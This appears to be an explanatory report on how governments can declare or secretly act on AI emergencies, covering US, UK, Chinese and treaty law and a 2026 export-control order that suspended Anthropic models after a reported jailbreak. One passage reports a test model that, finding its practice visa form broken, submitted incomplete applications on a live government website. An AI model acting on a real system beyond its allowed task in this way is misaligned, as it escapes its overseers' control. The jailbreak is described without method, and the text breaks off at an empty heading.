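# Announcing an AI emergency or acting on it in secret

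## What an AI emergency determination is, and which parts can be kept secret

An AI emergency determination is an official conclusion that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a development in AI, has created an emergency that justifies government action. The cause could be a model that can break into electricity networks, the theft of such a model by a foreign state, or a system that its operators can no longer shut down. The government then has to decide whom to tell. It can announce the emergency to everyone, as governments do after earthquakes, or act on a confidential finding, as they often do with intelligence about spies and terrorists. There are also many options in between.

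### Determinations, declarations and confidential findings

Suppose a government laboratory tests a new AI model before its release and finds that, without human help, the model can take over the control software used by most of the country's water utilities. The responsible minister compares the test report with a threshold the government set earlier and concludes that the country faces an emergency. That conclusion is the *determination*, and it exists from the moment the minister reaches it, whether or not anyone else knows about it.

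If the minister publicly proclaims the emergency, the determination becomes a *declaration*. Ministers usually do this because many emergency statutes give a government extra powers only after a proclamation. If the minister tells only the model's developer, the maker of the control software and a few senior legislators, the determination is a *confidential finding*.

*Classified* is narrower than confidential. The law restricts classified information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. If a ministry sends a letter to one company and merely does not publish it, the letter is confidential but not classified. The engineer who could repair the water software probably has no clearance, so a minister who classifies the test report may be unable to show it to the person who most needs it.

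### The five parts of a determination

A determination has five parts, and a government can publish or withhold each of them separately.

| Part | What it contains | In the water example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The fact that an official has made a determination | The minister has found an AI emergency |
| Legal basis | The power on which the government relies | The section of the security or emergency law that the minister invokes |
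| Measures | What the government does or orders | A ban on the model's release; an order to utilities to take control systems off the internet |
| Criteria | The general test for an emergency | Any AI model that can disable essential services without human help |
| Evidence | The facts that meet the test | The laboratory's report, including the software flaws that the model exploited |

The minister could put the laboratory's report in a *classified annex*, a secret attachment to a public document, and publish everything else. The public would then know that an emergency exists, what the government is doing about it and under which law, and what would count as another emergency, but would have to trust that the facts meet the test. A government could also publish its criteria years in advance and never reveal that a particular model has met them. Or it could order the utilities to install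 a repair and describe the work as routine maintenance, which would make the measure public but hide the reason for it.

Some of these arrangements are hard to maintain. An order to one developer can stay private for a while, but an order to several thousand water utilities is unlikely to, and anyone who sees it can guess at much of what is still secret.

Partial disclosure of this kind already happens without any declaration. On 1 December 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks, confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" attacks in which intruders used AI tools to automate stages of a break-in. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that a spokesperson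 declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

Four considerations bear on what to publish:

- **Democratic accountability:** legislators, courts and voters cannot check a power if they do not know that the government is using it.
- **Coordination with developers:** companies may share more with officials in private, but a measure that depends on many firms has to reach people well outside a small trusted circle.
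- **Panic:** an announcement may set off behaviour that does harm of its own, such as a run on banks or bottled water, although official silence during visible trouble can frighten people too.
- **What attackers and rivals learn:** a description of a dangerous capability may help someone to reproduce it, or confirm to a rival state that it is achievable.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

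As of early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have formally declared an AI emergency. The United States did act confidentially on AI models during the year, including through a June order to the developer Anthropic. Several public events elsewhere resembled a declaration closely enough to cause confusion.

In the best-known declaration of an AI emergency, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate on 2 December that "AI is a national emergency" and demanded immediate action from Congress. The speech changed no law, and no vote followed. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders wants Congress to pass a bill that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill has not moved since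 it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, and that it could cost millions of jobs. He also pointed to recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email and to a reported rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, which he thought might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns in infrastructure. Of the five parts above, the speech had evidence of a sort and proposed measures, but no legal basis. Its criteria are also unclear. The reasons range from human extinction to the well-being of children, so it is difficult to say what would have to change for the emergency to end.

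The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, published a reply with two objections. The first is that claiming an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack, came later. The second is the loss of AI's benefits, such as help in responding to natural disasters and in finding cooling towers likely to harbour Legionnaires' disease. The second objection is much stronger against a pause on AI than against declaring an emergency, because a president could declare one and choose a milder measure. The first would apply to a president as much as to a senator, but it assumes that people take a warning less seriously after a false alarm. The reply mentions earlier fears, such as those about the Y2K computer bug and the 2019 language model GPT-2, but gives no case in which an early alarm caused people to ignore a later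 one. Sanders said that critics who call him alarmist are asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies.

In the autumn of 2026 more than 20 major Japanese companies reported breaches of their systems, and UA.News' *Japan has declared a state of emergency in cyberspace* mistakenly reported that the country had made such a declaration. The headline was based on a remark by Masaaki Taira, head of the National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters. That headquarters belongs to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, not the government, as is clear from Jiji Press' *情報流出頻発、政府体制整備へ*, a 23 October report on the party's proposals. The party spoke only of the "eve" of a cyber emergency. UA.News also noted that nobody had established a direct link between the attacks and AI.

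The Japanese government held a meeting of ministers on 26 October, where Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised a package of emergency measures by the following week and asked officials to bring forward AI-assisted checks of government systems, according to Jiji Press' *高市首相、能動防御「戦略的に実行」*. Taira had wanted a more visible response. In an interview with the business magazine Toyo Keizai, *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）*, he said that people in his constituency were frightened, and that this was why the government should state clearly that the attacks were its top priority. He was relying on his own impression of his voters, but his argument contradicts the common assumption that anxiety is a reason to say less.

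Suisun City, California, a community of about 30,000 people, formally declared an emergency in August 2026 after malware hit its 911 systems. TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026) describes a cyberattack, not an AI emergency. In October, Virginia's governor instead ordered officials to prepare a response plan for AI-related cyberattacks, according to StateScoop's *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks* (2026). Such a plan leaves the decision to declare an emergency for later.

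### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is the federal body closest to these questions. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news outlet, reported that President Trump set it up on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the administration's AI strategy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

Trump has directed the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents. Most publications have declined to follow, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Elsewhere the term still means AI far beyond human ability, which is how Sanders uses it when he proposes a ban. A federal notice about an "SI incident" may therefore concern an ordinary present-day model, and a reader who doesn't know the new usage could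 think the incident is much more serious. The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates investigations and prosecutions and serves as the department's contact point with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The Force has 120 days to produce its recommendations. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it 1 February. At the first meeting, the members agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. According to the White House account that Stan cites, they discussed no new laws or rules.

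Incident reporting is a priority. In the first case, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It then asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for laboratories to alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton has said that the Force is considering mandatory reports.

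This work concerns what companies tell the government. The government decides separately what to tell the public. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance for developers from NIST, NSA and CISA, likewise lists "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" as separate practices.

### Research on AI emergency preparedness

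Published work on preparing for AI emergencies contains little about communicating with the public. It deals mainly with how a government would notice an emergency and which officials would act.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios for the US government: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include expert-staffed hotlines, auditors inside AI companies, regular drills, and "triggers" that specify when response plans should take effect. A new preparedness unit would alert national security advisers in an emergency. None of the ten recommendations concerns telling the public.

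The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, suggests in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that a well-practised response to incidents would prevent panic, so that single setbacks do not hold back American AI for years. CNAS recommends contingency plans for AI risk scenarios and regular reports to Congress, but its recommendations do not include a plan for a public announcement. Competent officials may well keep people calm, but people would still need to hear something while those officials were working.

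The newest of these studies, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), is more useful on criteria. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues propose rating what a government must be able to do against a library of 28 crisis scenarios. Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and they call the numbers illustrative. They warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block coordinated action, which is a reason to settle the criteria before a crisis. They also argue that allies could exchange the scenario library without classification problems, because it contains threat models and no intelligence. They concede that publication would expose gaps in a state's defences, but argue that an adversary could infer those gaps anyway. That argument is reasonable for general government functions, but it would not cover the laboratory report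 in the water example, which describes specific flaws that an attacker might not find alone. Mengesha and colleagues do not discuss public announcements in their main text.

The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from October 2026, comes closer to the subject, although its purpose is to prevent abuse of those powers. In it, Kevin Frazier argues that governors should not invoke emergency powers over AI without "objective, verifiable findings". Under his proposal, neither a surge of public anxiety nor a laboratory's internal warning without independent scrutiny would be enough by itself. If a finding has to be verifiable, someone other than the officials who made it must be able to see the criteria and at least some of the evidence. Publishing them would make this possible, and letting a court or legislative committee examine the evidence in private might too.

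## Finding out what the law requires to be published

Legal duties to publish usually apply to the powers a government uses rather than to its determination that an emergency exists. An official considering secrecy should therefore begin by listing the measures the emergency calls for.

In the water example, the minister wants to keep the model off the market, obtain the developer's test records and make the utilities disconnect their control systems. For each measure, an official finds the statute that would authorise it and checks whether the power exists only after a public declaration, whether the order must be published, who else must be told, and when it lapses unless publicly renewed. If the developer accepts a measure voluntarily, the government needs no statute and usually does not have to announce it.

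Publication requirements are difficult to identify in the United States. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the country has no comprehensive federal regulation of AI. Officials therefore have to use powers from statutes on sanctions, exports and industrial production, each with its own rules on disclosure.

### US powers that require a public declaration

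The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) controls the use of emergency powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. It contains no power of its own over an AI company. The text, the U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, sets out a sequence:

1. The president declares a national emergency, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the federal government's official journal.
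2. The president names the provisions of law that officials will use, either in the declaration or in executive orders that also appear in the Federal Register. Nobody may use the emergency powers before then.
3. The president promptly sends Congress all significant orders issued under the emergency, "under means to assure confidentiality where appropriate".
4. The president reports to Congress on what the emergency has cost in each six-month period.
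5. In the 90 days before each anniversary, the president publishes a renewal notice. Without one, the emergency ends.

The powers take effect only if the president follows the publication rule when declaring the emergency. A company that received an order under a secret proclamation would therefore have a strong argument that the order was void.

The NEA requires the president to make public two of the five parts of a determination: its existence and its legal basis. It allows secrecy about the measures, because the third step lets the president send later orders to Congress confidentially. It does not define a national emergency, so it requires no published criteria, and it does not require evidence either.

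Past declarations, several of which the U.S. Code reprints, vary accordingly in how much they disclose. President Trump's COVID-19 proclamation of March 2020 reported that 1,645 people in 47 states had been infected. His order two months later stated that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in the electricity grid, but its findings named no country and described no incident. An AI declaration as sparse as the grid order would probably satisfy the NEA but give the public very little information.

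Presidents have also backdated emergencies. George W. Bush signed his proclamation on 14 September 2001 and dated the emergency from the attacks three days earlier. The COVID-19 proclamation, signed on 13 March 2020, took effect from 1 March. A president could keep an AI determination confidential for some days and then announce that the emergency had already begun. The second step suggests that officials could not have used the emergency powers in the meantime, whatever start date the president chose.

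The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the most useful of the statutes that an emergency declaration makes available. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* allows the president to block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president could use this power to stop a developer from selling access to foreign customers, or to freeze the assets of a foreign group that had stolen a model.

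IEEPA has two limits that matter for AI. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. A theft by a foreign state fits this requirement much better than the water example, where the danger is an American laboratory's own model. The Act also exempts information and informational materials, including publications, films and news feeds. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Whether the exemption protects a model's outputs, or the model itself, is unsettled.

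IEEPA requires a new declaration for each new threat, but a president can act without one if the danger falls within a declaration already in force. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have repeatedly renewed it. A president might not have to announce a new emergency to freeze the assets of hackers using a stolen AI model, although sanctions only work if banks know whose accounts to freeze.

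The law requires the president to tell Congress much more than the public. Under the U.S. Code, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using IEEPA and report to it immediately afterwards. The report must explain the circumstances, why they amount to an extraordinary foreign threat, what the president will do, why those actions are necessary and which countries they affect. The president must then report again at least every six months. These provisions don't require the president to publish the reports, so the evidence can stay with legislators.

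State governors can also act by public declaration. According to the Cato Institute, many state statutes define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. These powers could apply to an AI data centre in the state. Some states limited them after COVID-19. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

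### US powers that can stay private

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) applies without a declared emergency. It regulates exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, and it covers transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the department may tell people they need an export licence either by changing its regulations or "individually by specific notice".

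The individual notice is called an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. They often precede wider, public restrictions.

Officials can choose how publicly to impose a requirement without changing its legal effect. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* is one of the two provisions the Commerce Department cited in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Under that rule, BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence by sending it a specific notice, by amending the regulations in the Federal Register or by publishing a separate notification there. The licence requirement applies in all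 three cases, with a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence.

Other parts of ECRA help to keep such a letter private:

- The department must withhold licence applications, licensing decisions and related information from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. This also exempts them from freedom of information requests.
- The Act removes most of the normal administrative procedure for federal agencies, including public notice and comment before a new rule.
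- The president may give companies classified information to help them to comply, and may grant security clearances to the people responsible, under another section of the U.S. Code. This would help with the engineer in the water example who has no clearance.

Congress can obtain information that is kept from the public. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request any information obtained under the Act, so the opposition can ask without the majority's permission, but the request is only useful if the member knows what to ask for. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

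The other provision behind the June letter concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". The department may impose interim controls by informing one person that a licence is required, but only on technology the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and a comment period. An official who relies on this provision has to check whether that process has taken place. The department must also report to eight congressional committees at least every 180 days on its actions under the section.

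ECRA also places a general duty on the commerce secretary to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy, regulations and procedures. If the department tells one company that it now treats access to an AI model as an export, other companies could reasonably call that a change in policy. But "appropriately" gives officials considerable discretion, and the Act excludes the usual statutory route for challenging an agency in court.

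These rules bind the government and Congress but place no general duty of silence on a company that receives a letter. Anthropic announced the June order itself. To keep a company quiet, officials need its agreement or a separate legal basis, such as the letter's contents being classified.

The president can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) without a declared emergency. It lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders, and it defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could use it to make a developer set aside computing capacity and staff to help repair the water software. A separate provision lets the government demand records. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump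 revoked that executive order in January 2025.

The DPA requires the government to publish regulations, but it has no general requirement to publish an order to a single company. It also restricts disclosure of information that companies provide in confidence. Because Congress designed the DPA to get things produced and delivered, it would be a less certain basis for banning the release of a model.

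Some uses of the Defense Production Act (DPA) are public. On 22 October 2026, Trump determined in a presidential memo that oil production and refining were essential to national defence, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The determination made federal financial support possible. An order to one AI developer to put government work first would not need such a memo.

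Officials should check that the DPA is still in force before they plan around it. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would have moved the date to 11 December, and Trump's use of the Act in October suggests that Congress extended it in some form. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, also from the Congressional Research Service, describes a separate House bill that would add five years.

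### Presidential emergency action documents

Presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials write in advance and keep secret, for the president to sign in a crisis. The Eisenhower administration began writing them in the 1950s to prepare for a Soviet nuclear attack. No administration has published a PEAD, and no president is known to have used one.

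Outsiders know about these documents from references in declassified memos, budget papers and presidential library files, many of them collected by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. The early drafts reportedly covered martial law, news censorship, the detention of people considered dangerous and the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Justice Department budget papers from the 2010s mention 56 documents. Files from the George W. Bush administration show that officials revised the collection after the 2001 attacks and considered the president's powers over communications networks. Outsiders do not know whether any current document deals with AI.

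A PEAD gives the president no new power. If it relies on a statute, the president has to meet that statute's conditions when signing it. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which contains the main emergency power over communications networks, requires a presidential proclamation, and IEEPA requires a declaration under the NEA. The president therefore can't use these powers in secret, even if the PEAD was prepared in secret.

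The NEA's publication rules apply to powers that Congress has granted by statute, so they would not clearly cover a draft order that relies on powers the president claims directly from the Constitution. Nor does the NEA require the president to show the drafts to Congress, though members have introduced bills to change this. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the documents only speed up public emergency procedures or are intended to avoid them.

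### British and Chinese emergency law

Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers wider powers than any of the US statutes above, and it requires them to act in public. Emergency regulations may do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting supplies of water, energy, food or money, so the water example would qualify. Ministers could ban the model, take over equipment and order every utility to disconnect.

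The regulations must open with a statement that specifies the nature of the emergency and declares that the legal conditions are met. A senior minister must then lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is not sitting, it must be recalled.

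This Act requires the existence, legal basis and measures of a determination to be public, but not the evidence, so the laboratory's report could stay in a classified annex. British governments have avoided using Part 2. During COVID-19, they relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament instead.

China's Emergency Response Law, as revised in 2024, requires governments at every level to promptly publish information about emergencies and the decisions, orders and measures they adopt in response. It also prohibits people from fabricating or deliberately spreading false information about an emergency, which gives the authorities control over competing accounts.

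Zhang and colleagues show that Chinese emergency planning already includes AI. A national emergency plan from February 2025 listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical guidelines for generative AI services, finalised that September, define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the law's four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

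How Chinese officials categorise an AI incident could affect what the public hears. The law's colour-coded warnings, from blue up to red, apply to natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents, but not to "social security" incidents, a category that covers threats to public order. Officials might therefore issue a coloured warning if a model damaged a power station by accident, but not if someone used the same model to attack it deliberately. China's secrecy law also allows officials to keep matters of national security secret, which weakens the duty to publish.

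### Human rights treaties

Two treaties add publicity requirements when a government suspends rights. Most measures against an AI developer would not require a suspension, because both treaties permit ordinary legal restrictions on expression or movement for reasons such as national security. A government would need to suspend rights for more drastic measures, such as detaining a laboratory's staff without the normal safeguards.

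Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", provided the state has officially proclaimed the emergency. The state must immediately tell the other parties to the treaty, through the UN secretary-general, which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture. The Covenant binds the United States and the United Kingdom. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

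Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state that derogates from the Convention to keep the secretary-general of the Council of Europe fully informed of its measures and the reasons for them. It does not expressly require the state to proclaim an emergency at home. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights observed that nothing in the Convention requires a state to publish its notice of derogation domestically.

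Article 15 nevertheless requires states to respect their other international obligations, including the Covenant's rule on proclamation. In *Brannigan and McBride v United Kingdom* (1993), the court accepted a statement by the home secretary in the House of Commons as sufficiently formal and public. A European government suspending rights can meet the proclamation rule with a simple public statement, but a confidential finding would not be enough.

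### The powers compared

| Power | What it permits against an AI developer | What must be published | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US) | Nothing directly; it unlocks powers in other statutes | The declaration, the statutes used and each yearly renewal | Congress |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | Blocking dealings that involve foreign interests | The emergency declaration on which it depends | Congress, with reasons, and again every six months |
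| "Is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act (US) | Requiring a licence for exports or for access by foreign nationals | No duty to publish the letter | The company; congressional committees on request or in periodic reports |
| Defense Production Act order (US) | Putting government work first; handing over records | No general duty to publish an order to one company | The company; Congress for some uses |
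| Presidential emergency action document (US) | Unknown; depends on the law behind it | Nothing while it is a draft | Nobody outside the executive branch while it is a draft |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 (UK) | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do | The regulations and a statement of the emergency | Parliament, which must approve within seven days |
| Emergency Response Law (China) | Emergency measures, such as restricting equipment or closing premises | Information about the emergency and the official response | The public; higher levels of government |
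| Article 4, International Covenant | Suspending some rights of the people affected | An official proclamation | Other parties, through the UN secretary-general |
| Article 15, European Convention | Suspending some rights of the people affected | No express duty in the article itself | The secretary-general of the Council of Europe |

The Covenant and the Convention only release a government from treaty obligations. It still needs a power in its own law.

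### Whether secrecy limits a government to narrower powers

A defender of secrecy could argue that secrecy limits a government, because a government that will not announce an emergency has to manage with smaller powers. British law supports this argument, since a minister who makes emergency regulations under Part 2 has to go before Parliament within days and cannot use Part 2 in secret. The treaties support it too, because a government cannot lawfully suspend Covenant rights without proclaiming an emergency.

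The claim is weaker in the United States. ECRA covers exports, while IEEPA covers almost any dealing with a foreign interest, but ECRA's penalties are no milder. A company that breaks an IEEPA order risks a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under ECRA, which can operate through a private letter, the fine is $300,000 or twice the value, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations of either law carry up to 20 years in prison. British emergency regulations are broad, but they cannot create an offence with a sentence of more than three months.

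The power to act privately also lasts longer. A declared national emergency ends after a year unless the president publicly renews it, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that ECRA has no expiry date. An "is informed" letter does not depend on a declared emergency.

Secrecy limits how many people a government can command, since nobody can obey a rule they have never heard of. Confidential powers are therefore most practical against a few large companies, which is where frontier AI development is concentrated. A public declaration would add less when the government needs to command only these companies than it would in a flood or an epidemic.

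Officials may also read a private power broadly, and few outsiders are in a position to object. The June 2026 letter required a licence for access by any foreign national anywhere, and Anthropic shut the models off for all users because it could not quickly separate foreign nationals from everyone else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those legal grounds "without precedent". One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. If a court accepted that argument, the private power would be narrower in law than the department had treated it, but Anthropic had already obeyed the order.

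## How confidential US findings about AI models worked in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration took two actions on AI models and kept important parts of each from the public. On 2 June the president signed an executive order, published in full, that set up a partly classified review of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off two models for all customers worldwide.

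In both cases, officials judged that AI models with advanced hacking abilities could threaten national security, and they kept most of their reasoning from the public. Neither action was an emergency declaration or relied on emergency powers, but both are useful evidence because a government that handled an AI emergency this way would face the same practical problems: how quickly a private order takes effect, how long it stays private, and what people assume when they cannot see the reasons. In a real emergency, visible damage would probably make it harder to stay silent.

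### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic's Fable 5 was a version of a more capable model, Mythos 5, and had safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. Amazon researchers reported a possible *jailbreak*, a way around such safeguards. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to senior officials.

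In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without describing it. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

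Some later accounts attribute the 90-minute deadline to the letter, including Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over AI secrecy. If the Anthropic source is right, the deadline was set in the phone call and expired almost three hours before the letter arrived, so the company would have faced a demand without a written order. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also reports the 90 minutes, but it too relies on a person close to the company.

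The letter barred access only by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not effectively check its users' nationality (Fortune, 2026), so it disabled both models for everyone that evening and publicly announced the shutdown. According to Anthropic, officials had already demanded by phone that it withdraw the models completely. The letter may therefore have been limited to foreign nationals because of the limits of export law, rather than because officials were worried only about foreign users.

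The Commerce Department restored access in stages. Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington over the weekend, and its staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

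The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after a 19-day shutdown. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement, in which the company promised to begin restoring access the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the change in a post on X.

### Contents of the letter

Bloomberg News published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the letter's central instruction, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred the models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but he set no end date for the restrictions and did not explain why they were necessary.

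He cited two legal provisions but did not show how they applied. One concerns exports that could help foreign military intelligence, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any such use of the models. The essay also argues that letting someone put questions to a model probably does not count as an export at all, because the user never receives the model's code or its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training.

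BIS's published guidance supported that doubt. Mayer Brown points out that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless the user also received technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June, and a developer that had read them would have had no warning that the department now took a different view.

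A defender of the order could reply that no earlier cloud software had comparable abilities. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models gives some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use them. That would justify a new interpretation of the law, but it does not explain why the department told only one company about it.

### The disputed jailbreak

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic described it as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak, and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities.

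Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune. They also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Mayer Brown summarises public reports that mention access to much greater abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw, and officials had an interest in defending a drastic step, but only Anthropic published a detailed account. By the evening of 12 June, the government had given the company only verbal evidence, though the company had also reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Outsiders could weigh Anthropic's specific claims only against general ones from unnamed officials, which put the government at a disadvantage even if it was right.

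The second letter did not settle the dispute. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. The company may have repaired a serious flaw, or officials may have come to accept that the flaw was minor. Other developers needed to know which, because their own models might share a serious flaw, while a minor one would mean that the government could order a shutdown over something similar.

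### Speculation about motive

Observers had no official explanation for the order, only several possible ones. Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict since February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contract terms. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company is challenging in court. Some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

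Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were extremely hawkish about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's own publicity. He thought the government had believed the company's claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. Nolan also mentions reported fears that people in China had gained unauthorised access.

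Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, how a developer could remove it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. The guidance could leave out instructions for the jailbreak. Publishing it probably would not have persuaded everyone, because officials acting on a grudge can also give a plausible reason. But critics could have checked the stated reason against the department's treatment of other companies.

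### How long each part stayed secret

| Part of the determination | When the public learned it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The same evening | Anthropic |
| Legal basis | "National security authorities" the same evening; the exact provisions after four days | Anthropic; the leaked letter |
| Measures | In outline the same evening; the full wording after four days | Anthropic; the leaked letter |
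| Criteria | No disclosure | None |
| Evidence | Anthropic's description the same evening; no official account | Anthropic |

The department kept the order's existence secret for only a few hours, and could hardly have kept it secret for longer. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so they would have noticed its disappearance even if the company had given no reason. An order to stop an unreleased model would be much easier to hide.

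Members of Congress had little more information about the order than the public did. When some of them wrote to the department on 18 June, they based their description of the order on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts, according to the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office.

### Executive Order 14409

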